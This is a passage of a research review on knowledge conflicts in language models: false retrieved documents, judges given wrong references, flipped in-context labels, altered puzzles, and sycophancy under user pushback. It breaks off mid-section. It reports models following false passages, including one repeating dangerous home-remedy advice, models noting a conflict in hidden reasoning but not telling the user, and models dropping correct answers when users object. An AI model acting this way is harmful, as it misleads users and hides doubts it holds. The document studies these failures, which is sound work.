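A model can err by keeping a wrong stored answer or by following a wrong document. A benchmark that always treats the document as right detects only the first error. *ClashEval* (2024) measured both in six models and found that leading models were much more likely to follow a wrong document than to ignore a right one. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer between 4% and 7% of the time. When only the stored answer was right, GPT-4o followed the wrong document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

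ConflictBank, another 2024 benchmark, contains false claims and supporting evidence built from Wikidata. According to Triedman and Shmatikov's summary, models were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with their stored knowledge. Reasonable contradictions close to a model's knowledge confused it more than plain factual errors did.

Xie and colleagues found a similar preference when they showed models evidence for both answers. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% when both passages contradicted its stored answer, but 65.4% when one supported it and the other contradicted it. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong passages that favour opposite answers cancel out, so a model that weighs them fairly would still be expected to prefer its stored answer.

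That defence does not cover the effect of order. Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 83% when it came last. The two prompts contained the same evidence, so at least one of these results must reflect a bias.

### Earlier answers and well-known facts

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. He sorted the questions into three equal groups by the subject's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. The contradicting evidence was always a single sentence. For *Supercock*, an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis, the prompt stated that the director was David Nutter.

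In the simplest version, the false sentence appeared just before the question. In another, the model's own unaided answer appeared as its previous turn. The user then replied that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Obscure subjects, after own answer | Well-known subjects, after own answer |
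|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Four of the five models followed a single supplied sentence almost every time, however famous the subject. When the conversation included their own answer, all but Gemini became clearly more resistant, and they resisted most on well-known subjects. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies.

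Quoting the model's earlier answer in a single message, followed by the false sentence, was less effective. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that seeing its own words in an earlier turn makes a model defend them. But in the conversation, unlike in the single message, the user also said that a new source disagreed. This may have alerted the model to a conflict it would otherwise have overlooked, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

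To measure the effect of fame, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of an outcome as a straight line:

log-odds of following = constant + β × ln(monthly page views + 1)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, β is −0.391. Going from 100 page views a month to 10,000 adds about 4.6 to the natural logarithm of page views, which lowers the log-odds of following the false sentence by 0.391 × 4.6, or 1.80. If Claude follows the false sentence 95% of the time for the less popular subject (log-odds of 2.94), it would follow it 76% of the time for the more popular one (log-odds of 1.14). Each further tenfold increase in page views would multiply the odds by about 0.41.

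The coefficients for the other models lie between −0.38 and −0.50. Gemini's is the least certain, because its trend was no longer statistically significant when replies that gave neither answer counted as a separate outcome.

Page views are a proxy here for how often a fact appeared in training, and so for the strength of the prior. They may also indicate whether the model knew the fact. Unaided, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on obscure subjects many were only guessing. In the version that quoted the model's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time when that answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. Jeripity Venkata's regression does not control for whether the model knew the fact.

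Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 open models gave stored answers more often for more common country names, but they found no such relationship in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. This may be because models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly. Larger models also gave more stored answers overall, partly because small models had less to recall. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights could not name any book's author unaided, so when they accepted a false one, that hardly counts as overriding a prior.

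Jeripity Venkata's study has other limits. He worked alone and used short artificial sentences, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The paper also contains errors. Its discussion says GPT-5.5 follows false claims about well-known facts 94.6% of the time, but that is the rate for obscure facts, and the correct figure is 71.0%. The reference list attaches the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper to a different title and authors. A regression that pools the five models gives a coefficient of −0.92, roughly twice the size of those for the individual models, and the paper doesn't explain why. Switching from natural to base-10 logarithms would produce a difference of about that size. These problems don't undermine the main pattern in the table, but the exact figures need replication.

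### What the task asks for

Changing the instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study. He gave the models 100 of the questions with the same false sentences. When he told them to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the share of answers that matched the document fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

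So although these models almost always followed a lone sentence, that does not mean they had lost the stored fact or could not retrieve it. With no instruction, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to treat a statement placed before a question as something the user wants them to accept. When asked to ignore the statement, Llama and DeepSeek complied much less than the other three models. The warning about errors may explain part of the change, since it gave the models a reason to distrust the document in addition to the instruction to ignore it.

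In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) examined more systematically how a conflict's effect depends on the task. They took questions with at least two defensible answers and found which one each model gave by default. They then gave the model a passage that supported that answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, or one that contradicted it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

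Different tasks required the model to copy out a sentence from one of these passages, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge with the passage as a distraction, or report both views. A contradiction made little difference to copying, which doesn't require the model to decide what is true, but it lowered scores on all the other tasks.

When a task depends only on the passage, the model loses points by letting its stored belief influence the answer. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it, even though the prompt told it to rely only on the passage. The opposite error lowers scores on tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge, where the passage influences the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy on such a task fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction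 and 33.7% with a plausible one. Plausibility therefore hurts performance on tasks that call for stored knowledge, because it makes the model more likely to follow the passage.

A technique that makes models rely more on the passage should raise scores when the passage is supposed to decide the answer and lower them when the model's own knowledge is. Sun and colleagues found this pattern when they added an explanation of why the passage contradicts the model's belief. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version helped at least as much on passage-based questions and lowered scores less on questions about the model's own knowledge. When the task called for both the passage's view and the model's, however, the errors that remained after repetition tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often.

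These results seem to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models always followed the document when he told them to use only that. His test was easier because the models had to repeat a name from one sentence, and the false name was usually credible. Sun and colleagues used full passages, some deliberately absurd, and had the model write an explanation before choosing among four options. A stored belief has more opportunities to affect the answer in such a task.

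### Models that grade answers

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers. The model receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must say whether the candidate matches the reference. It should follow the reference even when the reference contradicts what it learned in training.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. Each judge graded two candidates, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, and should accept only the second. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

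With the original references, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions. Its accuracy fell to 49.8% when the references were replaced with random answers of the same type, and to 77.1% when the replacements were plausible. Across judges, accuracy dropped especially sharply on answers that matched the new reference, because the judges often rejected them.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to stored knowledge, and one of their tests strongly supports that explanation. They found questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with that answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same as with the original reference. The judges could evidently follow the grading procedure, and had trouble mainly when the new reference contradicted their own answers. They also did better on questions about fast-changing facts, which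 a model is less likely to have stored firmly.

Prompting only partly reduced the problem. A more direct instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on the random SciQ replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, perhaps because the reasoning led it to use more stored facts. With plausible replacements, the same request reduced the loss slightly.

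Newer models may have largely overcome this weakness. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets. On the random SciQ replacements, a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues stress that larger Llama and Qwen judges were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family, but their GPT-5 results suggest that the failure is not a basic limit of model judges.

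Sun and colleagues found the same problem in their own grading. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the humans, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed answer concerned whether people can treat toothache at home. The reference answer was yes, and the passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The tested model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because it was dangerous. That grade was wrong under the test's rules, though a user who wanted a safe answer would probably have agreed with it.

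### Documents from real use

Artificial passages let researchers control a conflict, but they may represent ordinary retrieval poorly. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hagström and colleagues that found that results from synthetic data do not always carry over to real documents. For example, assertive wording makes models more likely to follow a passage in controlled tests, but according to Jeripity Venkata's summary of Hagström and colleagues' results, it had almost no relation to whether models used real documents.

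Sun and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, in which models updated their answers from real documents more reliably than synthetic tests had suggested. The one persistent exception was that a model was more likely to keep its old, wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. This could happen often, since a real report that a capital has moved would normally name the old capital too.

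Software is a natural source of conflicts because library functions keep changing after a model's training has ended. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes to popular Python libraries. One release of SciPy, for instance, dropped its histogram function in favor of NumPy's. The researchers asked 11 models to write a short program using the new or changed function.

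Every prompt described the change to the function. With only this description, 74.6% of programs made at least some attempt to use the updated function, and 42.6% of those ran. When the prompt also included the function's official documentation, 92.9% made an attempt, and 66.4% of those ran. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all programs that did both, roughly 32% with the description alone and 62% with the documentation.

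Models had the most trouble with changes to an existing function's parameters, even when they were given the documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that these changes conflict most with the model's memory, since the function keeps its name and most of its usage. When they also asked the models to reason before writing code and check it afterwards, the share of programs that ran rose to about 74%.

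What the models had learned about older versions explains only some of these failures. Ashik and colleagues sorted the programs that still failed even with the documentation and the self-check. Among those that ignored the update, 42% left out what it required and only 16% used only the old function. Among those that adopted the update but crashed, the most common fault was a wrong parameter. The models also often failed with newly added functions, which had no old version to remember. To guarantee that the changes came after training, the researchers chose models with knowledge from 2023 or earlier, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so current models would probably do better than these rates suggest.

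Knowing that a function has changed appears to be a separate skill from being able to use it. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) reports that further training on unfamiliar functions helped models use other new functions mainly when the prompt also described those functions. Runnable examples combined with a clear specification of the function's inputs worked nearly as well as much longer documentation.

### Whether models report the conflict

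A model can also point out a contradiction to the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models do so: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 questions in health, economics and psychology that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without help. This is a stricter check of stored knowledge than Jeripity Venkata's, whose models often lacked the answer. Another model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, without being told which answer was right.

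In a multiple-choice test, most replies across the five models chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their stored answers most often. Only about a third of replies mentioned the contradiction, and those that did were much more likely to keep the stored answer. Psychology documents misled the models most and were flagged least.

Mentions of the conflict were considerably more common in the written reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen than in their explanations to the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning by default, so a user might see a confident answer based on a false document even though the reasoning included a note that the document looked wrong.

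Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating personal notes. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more high-stakes requests but was less likely to flag the error when it complied. Overall, the models flagged conflicts about equally often whether the stakes were high or low.

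The plausibility of the document had a much stronger effect. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The plausibility ratings came from the models themselves, so the most plausible documents were those that looked right to a model, and an expert might have caught more of them. Luo and colleagues also used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Given how much the instruction changed the models' behaviour in Jeripity Venkata's test, a system prompt that asks models to report contradictions might raise these rates.

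## When the usual meaning of a label beats the examples in the prompt

A retrieved document states the answer it supports. Examples are less direct, because the model has to infer from them how to treat the next case. To test whether a model can do this against its prior, researchers reverse the labels in the examples, as in this prompt about film reviews:

```
Mark each film review POS or NEG.

Review: A joy from start to finish.
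Label: NEG

Review: I walked out after an hour.
Label: POS

Review: Superb acting and a clever plot.
Label: NEG

Review: Dull, and far too long.
Label: POS

Review: I would happily see it again.
Label:
```

A model that has learned the pattern from the examples continues with NEG, and one that gives the labels their usual meaning continues with POS. The test is less clear-cut than it looks because the instruction in the first line uses POS and NEG without redefining them, which gives some support for answering POS. Some experiments leave out the instruction, so only the examples show what the labels mean.

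### How to read the score

Some studies grade answers by the original labels and others by the flipped ones, so the same score can have opposite meanings. In the example above, POS is the right answer under the original labels. Graded this way, a model that reads every review correctly and has fully learned the flip scores 0%, and a high score means that the model kept using the labels' usual meaning. With two equally common labels, 50% means that the examples stopped the model from favoring the usual meaning but didn't make it favor the flipped one.

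Real models misread some reviews, so even a complete flip rarely gives 0%. Let a be the model's accuracy with ordinary labels and f the share of cases in which it applies the flip. If the flip doesn't affect how well the model reads the reviews, then

score = (1 − f)·a + f·(1 − a)

When a is 80%, a complete flip gives a score of 20%. When f is one half, the score is 50% whatever the value of a. A model that guesses every label at random also scores 50%, so we can't tell from that score alone whether f is one half or the model is guessing.

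### Does a larger model follow the examples better?

An influential early experiment suggested that models hardly use the labels in the examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples, labeled either correctly or at random. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. On multiple-choice questions, the six-billion-weight GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples even when every label was wrong, though its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

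Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

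But random labels contain no consistent pattern, so they can't show whether a model can learn a new one. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all. They tested three families of OpenAI models (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two from Google (PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM). The six tasks each had two labels and included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and spotting duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and the researchers graded answers by the original labels.

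When all the labels were flipped, the score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula above, it applied the flip in about 84% of cases. Small models' scores barely fell. GPT-3 models' scores fell only to chance, so the examples removed their prior without reversing it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale.

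That conclusion depends on what counts as a large model. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, nearly three times as many as the middle-sized PaLM, but Wei and colleagues class it as small because it behaved like the small models, which makes the claim partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. The PaLM models are easier to compare because the three differ only in size. The lowest PaLM score with all labels flipped was 31%.

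A second test replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed near chance, and only the one with 540 billion did well. The usual meaning of the labels can't explain these failures, so the models must have trouble learning the pattern itself. The same trouble probably causes some of the small models' failures on flipped labels. But the models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones, so the usual meaning also makes flipped labels harder to learn.

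With unrelated labels, the smallest instruction-tuned model, Flan-PaLM, did 9.6 points better than the smallest PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, as a model that followed those labels would. The tuning seems to have made models better at learning from examples, but to have strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

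### Can examples fully overturn a preference?

Wei and colleagues recorded only final answers. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also recorded the probability the model assigned to each label. They did this after every example until the prompt reached the model's length limit. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, mostly without instruction tuning.

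Kossen and colleagues' results contradict those of Min and colleagues on random labels. When a model could do the task, random labels nearly always lowered the probability it gave to the correct label. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they used at most 16 examples, tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and measured the models' answers, which change less readily than probabilities. Kossen and colleagues also created a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to identify which of two of their paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have learned the pattern from the examples.

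The models also learned flipped labels well enough to beat chance, which Kossen and colleagues say doesn't support the claim that small models leave their predictions unchanged. But the models' uncertainty levelled off at a higher value than with ordinary labels. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than ordinary ones. Telling the model about the flip helped at first, but the benefit disappeared with more examples.

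Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't remove the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining. Their data don't quite establish this, because the prompts were already as long as the models allowed. Under the crossover formula, each further example adds less evidence than the last, so a curve still rising slowly would look much like one that had levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B eventually adopted the rotated finance labels that Bigelow and colleagues used, which fits the slow rise.

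The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models some prompts with ordinary labels followed by an equal number of flipped ones, and others with the flipped labels first. By the end of the prompt, the models favoured whichever pattern had come last. A few ordinary examples near the end of a prompt could therefore cancel much of the effect of earlier flipped ones.

Later experiments make a simple size threshold less plausible. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, among them state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. All of them scored better against the flipped labels when the prompt contained flipped examples, although models with attention gained most as the number of examples grew.

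Models still fail in this way, however. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with Yes and No swapped. Models did very badly when they only saw examples in the prompt, and significantly better when they were fine-tuned on the task. The swapped version was therefore learnable, but hard to learn from the prompt.

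### A zero that follows from the definition

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), small models seem never to adopt reversed labels. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using prompts like the one above with one to eight flipped examples. He reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that a few examples in a prompt cannot make models of this size adopt reversed labels.

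The override rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both in a task with two labels, because if the true label is POS, the flipped one is NEG. The same is true of tasks with three or four labels, because Krishna Kumar rotated their labels so that every label changed. The rate would be zero whether a model ignored the examples, guessed or learned the flip perfectly, so it gives no information about the model.

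In the study's test on IMDB film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label 51.6% of the time and the original label 48.4%. The usual interpretation is that the eight examples in the prompt cancelled the prior but did not overturn it. The next table shows accuracy on SST-2, another set of film reviews, measured against the original labels.

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped example | 4 flipped examples | 8 flipped examples |
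|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 76.1% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

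Every model moved towards the flipped labels. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B went well past chance, applying the flip in about 65% of cases by the formula. The largest GPT-3 has more than twenty times as many weights, yet it never got past chance in the tests by Wei and colleagues, even with four times as many examples. The tasks and prompts differed, but a model's training evidently matters as well as its size. Among the Gemma models, the middle-sized one kept the usual meaning most often.

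Accuracy was still falling for every model between four and eight examples, so the data can't show where it would have stopped. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the original labels less often than the instruction-tuned version on six of the eight tasks, which agrees with the earlier finding on instruction tuning.

Tasks with more than two labels give some support to Krishna Kumar's broader claim that the models become incoherent instead of learning the new meanings. When he rotated the labels for four news topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the original topic 43.9% of the time and the rotated one 20.8%, so more than a third of its answers matched neither. The examples disrupted the model's usual labeling but didn't teach it the rotation. However, there were only eight examples, about two per topic, which is little evidence for a four-way rotation.

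### Redefined symbols and memorized phrases

A prompt can also state a new meaning outright, as in the contest entry that sets π to 462 and asks the model whether the first digit of π is 4 or 3. In every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse on such redefinitions than the smallest, and more than half of the series ended at or below chance.

Two other winning entries used familiar wording instead of familiar meanings. One gave the model the opening "Absence makes the heart grow" and asked it to complete the quotation so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models chose "fonder" more often, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers may not be real errors, because a model could have written "fonder" and then added a new ending that finished with "heavy".

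In the other entry, the model had to copy a sentence that contained a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often. The tendency was stronger in models that had been through preference training or similar tuning, even though such training is meant to make them follow instructions. However, the worked examples in this prompt were weak evidence, because they showed the model copying correct sentences, which fits a rule of correcting mistakes as well as one of leaving them in.

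These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models were better at setting a prior aside. Both could be true if larger models have stronger priors and also learn more from examples. Their ability to learn from examples would help them much more with 32 consistent examples than with a single instruction. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this explanation. On six of the contest's eleven winning tasks, accuracy fell as models got larger but rose again for the largest models tested. With one worked demonstration added to the prompt, accuracy no longer declined steadily with size on any of the tasks, but either stayed flat or fell and then recovered.

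Reasoning before answering has had mixed effects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on the altered quotations the longer they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, but reasoning longer did not reduce its performance further.

### Well-known puzzles with a changed condition

Models as recent as those of early 2026 have failed altered versions of well-known puzzles. The prior is a remembered solution, and the evidence against it may be a single changed word. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered famous logic and mathematics puzzles to make them trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they were recalling the memorized solution.

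*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning that models write before making such errors. One of its puzzles begins like the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, but the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model wrote that they must be only temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated the statement as a typo and gave the Tower of Hanoi solution.

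Their test set has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. The researchers compared models trained to reason at length with counterparts that were not, or switched extended reasoning on and off in the same model. All the models received a request to work step by step. These are the accuracies on the puzzles:

| Model or pair | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
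| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Extended reasoning seriously hurt performance in three of these six cases and made little difference in two. In the sixth, QwQ-32B outscored its counterpart. Extended reasoning is therefore not a general cause of the failure. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a model that misreads one idea can lose many points.

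Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the early part of each solution took account of the changed condition. For Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, 96% of the puzzle solutions took account of it early on, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. Most solutions therefore began with the changed condition and later departed from it. To track this, the researchers compared each paragraph with solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply.

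A model can reasonably suspect a mistake when someone sends a famous puzzle with one word changed. The person may have misremembered it, and a helpful answer might address the puzzle they meant. But such suspicion can't explain all the errors, because most remained when Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to trust the wording or gave it similar hints. Its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%.

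Cutting off the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens helped more on the altered problems, raising accuracy to 51.5%. But it lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, because those need long solutions. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) describes a more selective method, which redirects the model only when its activations change abruptly. This consistently improved accuracy on the same puzzles. The method has no effect if the model finishes before any such change occurs, which typically happens when the stored prior is exceptionally strong.

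Longer reasoning can also lead a model to apply the wrong solution. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* includes trivial counting questions worded like famous paradoxes. One describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, and their reasoning often mentioned the paradox that the question resembled. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant puzzle sentences, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognize.

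The clearest recent evidence that memory is responsible comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which paired 30 well-known riddles with altered versions that need no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and counting the days gives the answer. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the real riddles (50.5%).

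Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to recite the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles would not explain these opposite effects. All nine models did worse on the altered versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least and answered 91% of all the questions correctly, so the failure varies considerably even among models released around the same time. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning and asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so their results don't show how the same models would do with time to check the wording.

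*MedEinst* (2026) tests models on medical cases that resemble a familiar diagnosis but have details altered to point away from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of the altered cases, a significantly higher rate than some less capable models had. *MedEinst* attributes this to stronger priors in larger models, but it also reports no meaningful correlation between size and robustness, which weakens that explanation as a general rule. In the flipped-label results, too, size alone was a poor guide to whether a model would follow the prompt.

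## When a user's opinion beats knowledge or a document

Models given flipped labels or altered puzzles kept a prior that the prompt should have displaced. Under pressure from users, they usually make the opposite mistake and abandon an answer they would otherwise get right. Users can apply this pressure in different ways, which need different explanations.

A user who says "I believe the answer is Sydney" when asking for Australia's capital contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If the prompt also includes a page from a current atlas that gives Canberra, the user's claim also conflicts with a document in the same context. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without offering another answer, so a model that changes its answer must generate the new one itself.

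Only the atlas case fits the description of a trained disposition overriding evidence. The prompt supports both answers, so a general tendency to trust the prompt can't explain a switch to Sydney. There must be another reason the model favours the user's remark over the page, which could be a habit of agreeing or just the remark's position in the prompt. The case where the user only expresses doubt is the hardest to interpret, because a model that changes its answer may have rechecked its work.

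Early research did not always keep these cases apart. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which most later papers cite, tested five models. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), models often changed their answers to factual questions after rebuttals such as "Are you sure?", even when the first answer was right. Huang and Zhang compared the designs of 14 earlier studies and found that Sharma and colleagues checked changed answers for correctness but only partly separated bare challenges from stated opinions. Later benchmarks have a similar problem. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), each one uses only objections that name an answer or only objections that don't.

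### Doubt without a rival answer

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on whether the user names an answer. Huang and Zhang had models judge 240 short moral stories as wrong or acceptable, then replayed each conversation with one added line from the user. Some lines stated the opposite verdict, and others only challenged the model's answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the share of changed verdicts, compared with a replay without the line.

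| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Mild challenge, no verdict stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Ten models were ranked by how much a user's opinion or polite challenge swayed them. The rankings were similar across different wordings of an opinion, with an average correlation of 0.82, and across different wordings of a challenge, at 0.88. But there was almost no correlation between the rankings for opinions and challenges (−0.01 on average), even though there were only two possible verdicts, so a bare challenge also implied which one the user preferred. When the models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely, this correlation rose to 0.65, though part of the increase may come from a tendency to say "no" under pressure.

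Huang and Zhang didn't treat the stories' consensus labels as the truth, so they measured only how far the verdicts moved. In their arithmetic test, they could score the changes as right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid its working in this test. It showed numerical working in 15% of its replies when the user added nothing and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite lines. At least 84% of the replies with new working ended on the correct side. After a mild challenge, Sonnet was about 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up correct answers. When the user stated an opposing opinion and Haiku showed no working, it switched 98% of the time.

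The strength of the prior mattered too, as the log-odds account predicts. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times without pressure. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where those verdicts clearly split than on stories where all 21 agreed. Even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict every time, a user's opinion still added 17.5 points to the rate at which it changed its verdict.

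### Users and documents in the same prompt

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured how stored knowledge, a user and a document each affect a model's answer. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, counting Qwen3 with and without written reasoning as separate models. The multiple-choice questions came from two datasets, one on everyday common sense and one on school mathematics.

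Each question appeared in 13 versions. One contained no claims. Four contained a single claim, right or wrong, from a user or a document. The other eight contained a claim from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

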